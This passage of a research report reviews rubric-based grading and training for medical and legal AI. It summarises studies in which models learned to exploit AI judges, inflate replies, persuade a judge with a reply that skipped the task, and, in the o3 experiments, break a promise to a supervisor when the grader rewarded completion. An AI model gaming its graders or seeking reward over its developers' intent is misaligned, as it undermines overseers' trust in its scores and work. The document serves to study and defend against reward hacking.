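OpenAI collected such decisions on a large scale in HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading the reply. Some conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The users include both laypeople and clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points.

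OpenAI tested the judge against 60,896 grades from physicians using macro F1, which averages the judge's accuracy at recognising criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it does not. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as the judge. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the judge was about as close to the physicians as they were to each other.

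OpenAI compared the judge's grades with physicians' on only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on criteria that physicians wrote for a specific conversation. Those made up 85% of the criteria used when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 summaries.

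Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the graded cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why. Differences in how strict the graders were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular combination of reply, criterion and physician, or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

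Physicians disagreed most often, at a rate of 30.0%, on whether a reply sought the right context. The rate was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for how replies expressed uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty seemed to make little difference, with physicians disagreeing on 13.4% of cases that had it and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explained only about 3% of its variation. A better judge would not help, because any verdict contradicts one of the physicians when two disagree.

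### Successors and scores

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers care consultations, documentation and medical research that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. According to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and reviewed each rubric over three phases, and OpenAI deliberately included more cases that were difficult for its own models. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) adds that the scoring penalises long replies.

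The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at release, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. By the summer, LLM Reference, an index of benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5.

Scores on the original HealthBench have hardly changed. OpenAI's o3 model scored 59.8 in 2025, according to a chart from OpenAI, and 31.6 on a subset of hard conversations. In June 2026 the best entry in LLM Reference's *HealthBench* was a preview of GPT-5.6, which scored 55.6, or 57.0 after adjusting for length. Reply length may partly explain why scores haven't risen, since longer replies can meet more criteria and newer models may write shorter ones.

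Models can outscore physicians on checklists that physicians wrote, so the people who write the criteria don't need to be able to write the best answer. But a checklist may also favour thorough writing over sound judgement, and readers can't tell from a high score which of the two produced it.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the company Scale AI used rubrics as a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Writing HealthBench's criteria had taken physicians a lot of work, so the researchers had language models write theirs. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using the question and a reference answer. It wrote 7.5 criteria per rubric on average and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely error). Another 20,000 rubrics covered science.

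One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity quickly is risky. The rubric has essential criteria for using the formula and for recommending about 150 units, and less important ones for explaining the caution and showing the calculation. A judge can apply these criteria with little medical knowledge, but if the reference answer were wrong, the judge would reward answers that repeated the mistake.

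The simplest way to combine the criteria is a weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric has three desired points, with weights of +5, +3 and +2, and one fault with a weight of −4. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer that avoids the fault earns 4 points. An answer that misses the second point and avoids the fault gets:

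(5 + 0 + 2 + 4) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 11/14, or 0.79

If the judge wrongly credits the second point, the reward rises to 14/14, or 1. In a group of eight answers that all deserve 0.79, one such error gives the misgraded answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as that of the only correct solution among eight attempts at a mathematics problem. If a particular phrase triggers the false credit, training will make the model use it more often. Researchers have found models exploiting medical rubrics in such ways.

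The score also depends on how faults are counted. An answer that contains the fault and misses the second point still gets 7/14, or 0.50. HealthBench's formula subtracts the fault's 4 points and divides by the positive points alone, so it would give the same answer 3/10, or 0.30.

The researchers compared this weighted share with a second method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each method, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall rating worked better, perhaps because fixed weights are hard to choose well. It produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over a judge that rated answers without a rubric or a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than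 rubrics written for each question.

Part of the 31% gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's way of grading, since that model also graded the HealthBench replies in this comparison. The 7% gain is more reliable because multiple-choice answers can be scored without a judge model. The 31% gain may also be partly because the baseline lacked the reference answers from which the rubrics came. A second experiment helps to separate the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. In every row of the table, the judge gave a single overall rating.

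| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone, or a rubric written without one, raised the score by about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by twelve. The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, provided the model that wrote them had a good answer to work from. This makes rubrics cheaper to produce, but each training question still needs a good answer.

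Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. The gain over plain ratings was largest for the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, which judged nearly as well as larger ones when given rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment in which using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

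Leaving out all the pitfall criteria didn't change the score, which stayed at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard to write because the writer has to anticipate a model's most common or serious mistakes.

### Errors that no criterion covers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much unanticipated errors matter. They took o3's replies to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered replies, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded the original and altered replies with the benchmark's rubric.

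The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original reply beat the altered one with a probability of 0.599, counting ties as half (0.5 is chance). On HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per conversation compared with HealthBench's 11, the result was close to chance. The rubrics favoured the original in a majority of pairs for only 3 of the 13 types of error. Clinicians agreed strongly that wrong doses could change treatment, but these were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, so a reward of this kind would not train a model to avoid them.

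Criteria that stated a specific fact worked best. In a separate test with AI-written rubrics, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties on hard cases from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list every fact that a reply might get wrong. When the researchers added a criterion for each type of error, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies but also flagged many real ones as fake, especially those too recent to be in its training data.

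Another remedy is a checker that splits a reply into claims and searches for evidence on each. Farrow and colleagues tried one on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, and it flagged the inserted error in about 78% of them. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Some of those claims may be real errors by o3, but nobody verified them, so the checker's false alarm rate is unknown.

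### Rewarding the steps or the outcome

Rubrics usually grade a finished reply, but diagnosis is a sequence of decisions about what to ask and when to stop. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, a study from November 2026, compared rewards for the final decision with rewards that also credit the steps. They built simulators for three tasks: renewing prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. A small medical model, MedGemma-4B, could ask about one finding at a time before choosing an action. The outcome reward was:

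reward = value of the action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

A correct action worth 0.90 therefore earns 0.81 after three questions and 0.87 after one, so the model scores higher if it guesses correctly after one question than if it gathers the evidence that would justify the same action. The guess will sometimes be wrong, but guessing can still score well on average when most patients are not in danger.

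The second reward added credit for each question in proportion to how much the answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. Murphy and Saenz had set the probabilities in the simulator themselves, so they could calculate this reduction exactly. They used the credit only in training and tested all the models with the outcome reward. The table gives the results for chest and abdominal pain, averaged over three training runs for the two trained models. The last column counts moderate-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best possible reward.

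| Training | Average reward | Questions asked | Moderate-risk cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Outcome and steps | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% |

The best possible procedure asks about 3.9 questions on average. Both kinds of training moved the model away from that number, but credit for the steps led it to make better use of the few questions it asked. The gain on the 35 moderate-risk cases is the strongest evidence of this, since the ranges of the average rewards overlap and the test set had only two high-risk cases. In one of the high-risk cases, the best procedure was to check four findings and begin emergency treatment. The model trained on outcomes most often asked one question and admitted the patient without emergency treatment.

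Step rewards need careful tuning. In the dosing task, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units. With a step reward of 0.1 per unit, such a question received 0.033, just above the 0.03 penalty for asking it. The model asked 2.7 questions on average at this setting, close to the ideal of about 3. It asked 1.2 with a step reward of 0.03 per unit and 4.1 with 0.2. Even the best setting did not raise the average reward, because asking questions brought little benefit in this task.

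The prescription task is the clearest example of average reward rising while the procedure gets worse. Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on examples of careful questioning. Reinforcement learning on outcomes then raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but its reward on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The model learned to ask fewer questions, 1.3 on average instead of 2.8. Adding credit for the steps raised the final high-risk reward only to 0.043.

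A model can thus choose the correct final action because it has enough evidence, because it guesses luckily, or because it chooses the same action for every patient. To tell these apart, evaluators need a record of what the model asked and separate scores for rare, dangerous cases. Good questions are harder to reward outside a simulator, because nobody knows the exact probabilities there. Hua and colleagues had an AI judge decide whether the requested tests could distinguish between the diseases on the model's list, and gave a bonus of 0.1 if so.

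## Experiments in which models learned to please the grader

Part of the gain that Gunjal and colleagues measured may have come from replies that suited the grader without being better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having other models re-grade the replies throughout training.

### Re-grading the replies

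The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others. Each question had its own AI-written rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Within each field, the runs differed only in the AI judge that decided whether a reply met each criterion. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same replies with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as rewards. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

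A rising reward can mean better replies or more judging errors. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge starts crediting 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

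The rise in errors among newly credited criteria is better evidence that the model exploited the judge than the level of errors is. The judge's verdicts on borderline replies can vary, so some of these errors would appear even if the model had learned nothing about the judge.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using macro-F1, the accuracy measure from HealthBench. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge scored about 80 in both fields, so it was as accurate as the panel by this measure, and the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two judges thus differed by only four to six points on a fixed set of answers, but training with them gave very different results.

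The two medical runs differed in the same way on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. The table gives percentage scores on 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations, graded by GPT-4.1.

| Training step | 0 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 21.4 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| Strong judge | 21.4 | 28.5 | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

Training against the weak judge helped at first. After step 200, the model lost about a fifth of its gains (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%), though at the end it still scored well above the untrained model. The weak judge's scores kept rising throughout the run, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

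### Three ways a judge gives false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described why each error happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judging failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
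| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises taking the tablets with food and avoiding alcohol | Mentions only the food |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that the rash is not contagious | Says that the child can go back to school |
| Accepting a loosely related statement | 29.4% | States that the second dose is due after six months | Recommends keeping vaccinations up to date |

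The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. All three favour a reply that touches on many topics over one that is exact about a few.

### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward the worse reply. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine things to mention and one point for making no factual errors. A short, accurate reply that mentions five of the nine scores 6 out of 10. A long reply that mentions eight but gets a dose wrong scores 8, so training against this rubric will favour the long reply.

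To look for this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare replies from the untrained model with replies from the model trained under the strong judge. With the medical rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

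| Quality | Untrained | Trained under the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, replies went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy for a model to add. Replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Replies that met more of the first kind of criterion also made more claims and so contained more false ones, though the proportion of claims that were false hardly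 changed.

This evidence is limited because the instructions for grading without a rubric favoured the untrained model's shorter replies, and no clinicians compared the two models' replies. The instructions were to score a reply that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, which is a reasonable standard for medical advice. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where training made replies 1.7 times as long, instead of 2.8 times. The overall rating there fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel's majority preferred the untrained model in 57% of the pairs that were not ties. On the same conversations, the trained model's HealthBench score had risen from about 21% to 31%. A model can therefore improve greatly on a physician-written rubric while strong graders consider its replies slightly worse overall.

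Re-grading replies with the same rubric and a better judge exposes judge error, while re-grading them with the same judges and no rubric exposes rubric error, which a better judge cannot remove. When GPT-5.4 rated replies without a rubric, its overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 after training under the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge prevented more than half of the drop in both fields, and the rest is what one would expect from rubrics that leave things out.

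### Planting a bias and waiting

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's preferences a model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) added known preferences to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One AI judge graded each answer by its rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain layout, a tone of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could date the start of the exploitation to the point where the bonus was pulling the total away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

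They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The model exploited the planted preference in six of the eight settings:

| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio at the start | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
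| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common among good ones. Within each set of tasks, the lower the ratio, the later the exploitation began. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it has a simple explanation. A feature that usually appears in poor answers lowers the model's rubric score, which offsets part of the bonus.

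*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, by which a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is:

p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it)

Here p is the share of answers that have the feature. The product of the first two factors is about 0.01 at p = 1% and 0.25 at p = 50%, so the same advantage in reward spreads a feature about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. This would produce a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues saw. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature grew by at least 40 points within 100 steps of the start. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked. The equation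 also fits the researchers' guess that the features were too rare for the model to find in the two settings without exploitation.

How much the planted bias hurt performance depended on what it rewarded. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words the score was 44.4, with a bonus for tone 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise 36.1, the only one of the three below the untrained model's score. The bonus of 0.5 was large and consistent, so these runs are better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it occurs with an ordinary judge.

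### Fooling a stronger judge

An experiment on general requests, including creative writing, gives reason to doubt that a strong enough judge solves even the first of the two problems, although Mahmoud and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge from the medical runs, as their reference for quality. They had it score well over 100,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9 and trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. On a fixed test set, the two types agreed with the reference about equally well.

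Models trained under the judges that did not reason soon earned higher and higher rewards while their scores from the reference judge fell. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics did not help. Models trained under reasoning judges earned high scores from both their training judges and the reference judge. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned a standard reply that did not do the task and persuaded the judge that no better reply was appropriate. The reference judge scored this reply highly even though its instructions already included a rule against answers written to win high scores.

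The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline's. On its creative-writing questions, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini.

The small judges may have picked up the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, since judges trained without that reasoning did not produce the same high scores. But this would not explain why the same replies also fooled GPT-4.1. Training also ran for up to 1,200 steps, more than twice as long as in the medical experiments, where the steady exploitation rates might not have lasted with longer training. As with the graders of proofs, different models can share a blind spot, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier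 judges are worth only about two independent votes. People discovered the problem here by reading a sample of the answers.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

One remedy is to make each criterion a less reliable source of reward without changing the judge or the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge graded all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable. On average, random removal does not change the relative importance of the criteria. But an answer that outscores the others because of one criterion loses its lead whenever that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better in many respects usually keeps its lead.

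The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, re-grade their answers to new questions. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on hard HealthBench conversations peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table shows Claude's average scores for this model late in training, from step 400 to 600.

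| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropping 60% of the criteria, which the researchers tried only in medicine, did worse than dropping none. The peak scores barely changed, so the method mainly slows the decline without stopping it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when none were dropped.

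Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, and reported a further gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points in every comparison.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and scores varied noticeably in the one setting that was repeated. The 4-billion-parameter model in medicine scored 23.2% without dropout. Two runs that dropped half the criteria independently scored 26.2% and 23.1%, a gain of three points in one and none in the other. Two runs that dropped similar criteria together scored 25.1% and 25.9%, both between the scores of the independent runs. The gain of about seven points in science is more convincing than the gain of two in medicine. The method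 also cannot supply a missing criterion, and because the re-grading used rubrics too, the experiment could not detect harm that no criterion covers.

Repairing the rubrics before training addresses that second problem. In *Rubric Armor* (October 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one AI agent attack each rubric by writing a bad answer that earns full marks. One example names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the city's name. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

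The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. They were barely longer, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Using an agent that described possible faults without writing an answer that had them raised the figure only to 71.7%. In training on 2,000 requests, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. However, GPT-4.1 graded those results, and the researchers call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. That evidence is that the lead persisted after corrections for length and style. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not track re-graded quality during training, and any fault that the attacking and judging models both miss will stay in the rubric.

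A developer can also accept that exploitation will start and try to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. At each checkpoint, the model answers 300 questions with the rubric in view, and the researchers compute how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

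The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, what it would write if it could see the rubric. If the model drifts towards replies that merely please the judge, the gap stops closing or widens again. In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. The measure also worked for the two larger models. All of these models belong to one family, and each setting was run only once.

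This signal measures how fully the model has learned the rubric, so it can detect only judge error. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, so it gave no warning that the panel, which graded without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's replies.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could detect exploitation from training records. The agent read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores from their six runs, without being told which biases they had planted. It identified the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The agent has not been tested on runs where the judge has several biases at once, as an ordinary judge would.

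### Whether more training teaches a model to seek reward

In all these experiments, the models picked up habits that a particular grader happened to reward. A more capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what a grader rewards and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

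The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

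| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points over the run. On 14 sets of programming tasks that tested harmless preferences, such as quotation mark style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the strength of the trend varied by set. A separate test used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained to cheat on software tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning one kind of cheating thus seems to make a model more attentive to graders in general.

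The trend over time comes from a single training run at one company and may not hold elsewhere. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results can be right, because the two models and their training differ in so many ways, but the Olmo result counts against the idea that any training with automatic rewards produces reward-seeking.

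The variety of the training may matter as well as its length. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 updates, divided evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced by 1,000 updates if there are 10 kinds, but by only 10 updates if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several laboratories, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including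 seeking reward. The prediction matters for fields like medicine and law because extending training to them makes it more varied.

Training on a variety of tasks does not by itself determine whether a model learns to do what the user wants or to please the grader, because both strategies work across many tasks. Both earn the same reward when the grader is right, but when it credits a vague or bloated reply, only the model that follows the grader collects the extra reward. Each such error pushes training toward pleasing the grader.

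## Law: which parts of legal work can be checked

A legal dispute may have no correct answer until a judge decides it, and another judge might decide it the other way. By contrast, a grade given to medical advice can be right or wrong, because the patient has a particular disease whether or not anyone diagnoses it.

### How much judges and lawyers disagree

US immigration judges in the same court apply the same law to asylum claims but grant them at very different rates. In San Francisco, the strictest judge granted 4.8% of claims over six years and the most lenient granted 97.1%, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In New York, the range was 2.6% to 92.4%. In another report, TRAC argues that the merits of the claims can't explain such gaps, and nationality doesn't fully explain them either. Colombian applicants in Miami once had a 5% chance of being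 granted asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

Asylum is probably an extreme case, because so much depends on whether the judge believes one witness. But lawyers also disagree when they only have to grade a text. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes 15 practice exams, each marked by 15 or 16 German graders who had the model solution. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average.

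Splitting the grade into yes-or-no criteria helps somewhat. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys who graded AI answers reached 0.644 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), legal and financial experts reached 0.589.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. German examiners are not allowed to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if they would have decided the case differently. AI judges seem to have trouble allowing for more than one defensible answer. In a Thai bar-exam study that Nagl describes, three examiners read an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was also defensible. A reward from such judges could train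 a model to avoid arguments that some courts would accept.

The right answer also changes with place and time. Firing an employee may be lawful in Texas but unlawful in France, and a memorandum that was correct last year may be wrong after a new statute or ruling. Drozdov and colleagues therefore attach a date to questions where the law may change.

Results are also a poor guide to the quality of legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief can lose because of unfavourable facts or the judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours its side. Most disputes settle, so no ruling tests the advice. A company that dismisses someone on terrible advice may still win because the employee files the claim a day late.

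### One memorandum, sorted by what can check it

Suppose a company dismissed a warehouse manager for sharing a password, two weeks after the manager complained about unpaid overtime. The company asks its lawyer whether the dismissal was lawful. The table lists the parts of the lawyer's memo from easiest to hardest to check.

| Part of the memorandum | What can check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
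| The cited cases exist and the quotations match | A program with a database of cases | Whether the cases are relevant |
| The manager's last day to sue | A program, once someone has written the rule as code | A dispute over when the letter arrived |
| Each cited case supports the claim attached to it | An AI judge with the text of the case | Cases the memorandum should have cited |
| The analysis covers every required issue | An AI judge with a rubric written by lawyers | Issues the lawyers didn't foresee |
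| The complaint was the real reason for the dismissal | Nothing automatic: it depends on witnesses and documents | |
| Whether to settle, and for how much | An experienced lawyer who knows the client and the opponent | Other experts may disagree, and events may never show who was right |

The last row depends on facts that may not be in any document, such as how much publicity the company can bear. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* (2026) describes legal judgement as knowing whether a clause is right for a particular deal, jurisdiction and counterparty. Lawyers acquire it by drafting hundreds of clauses and having senior colleagues harshly criticise them.

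### Checking citations

Invented citations are the easiest fault to catch, yet courts keep receiving them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, count over 1,000 court filings that contain them. They also gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Early models invented or mislabelled about 25% of their citations, the best version of GPT-4o from 2024 only 1.23%, and the later GPT-5.1 6.57%. A typical mislabelled citation is "995 F.2d 348", which one text attached to a grand jury case. The reference exists, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

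A database lookup immediately catches citations to cases that don't exist, so a reward could penalise every one. But a model trained on that reward alone would learn only to cite real cases, whether or not they support its argument.

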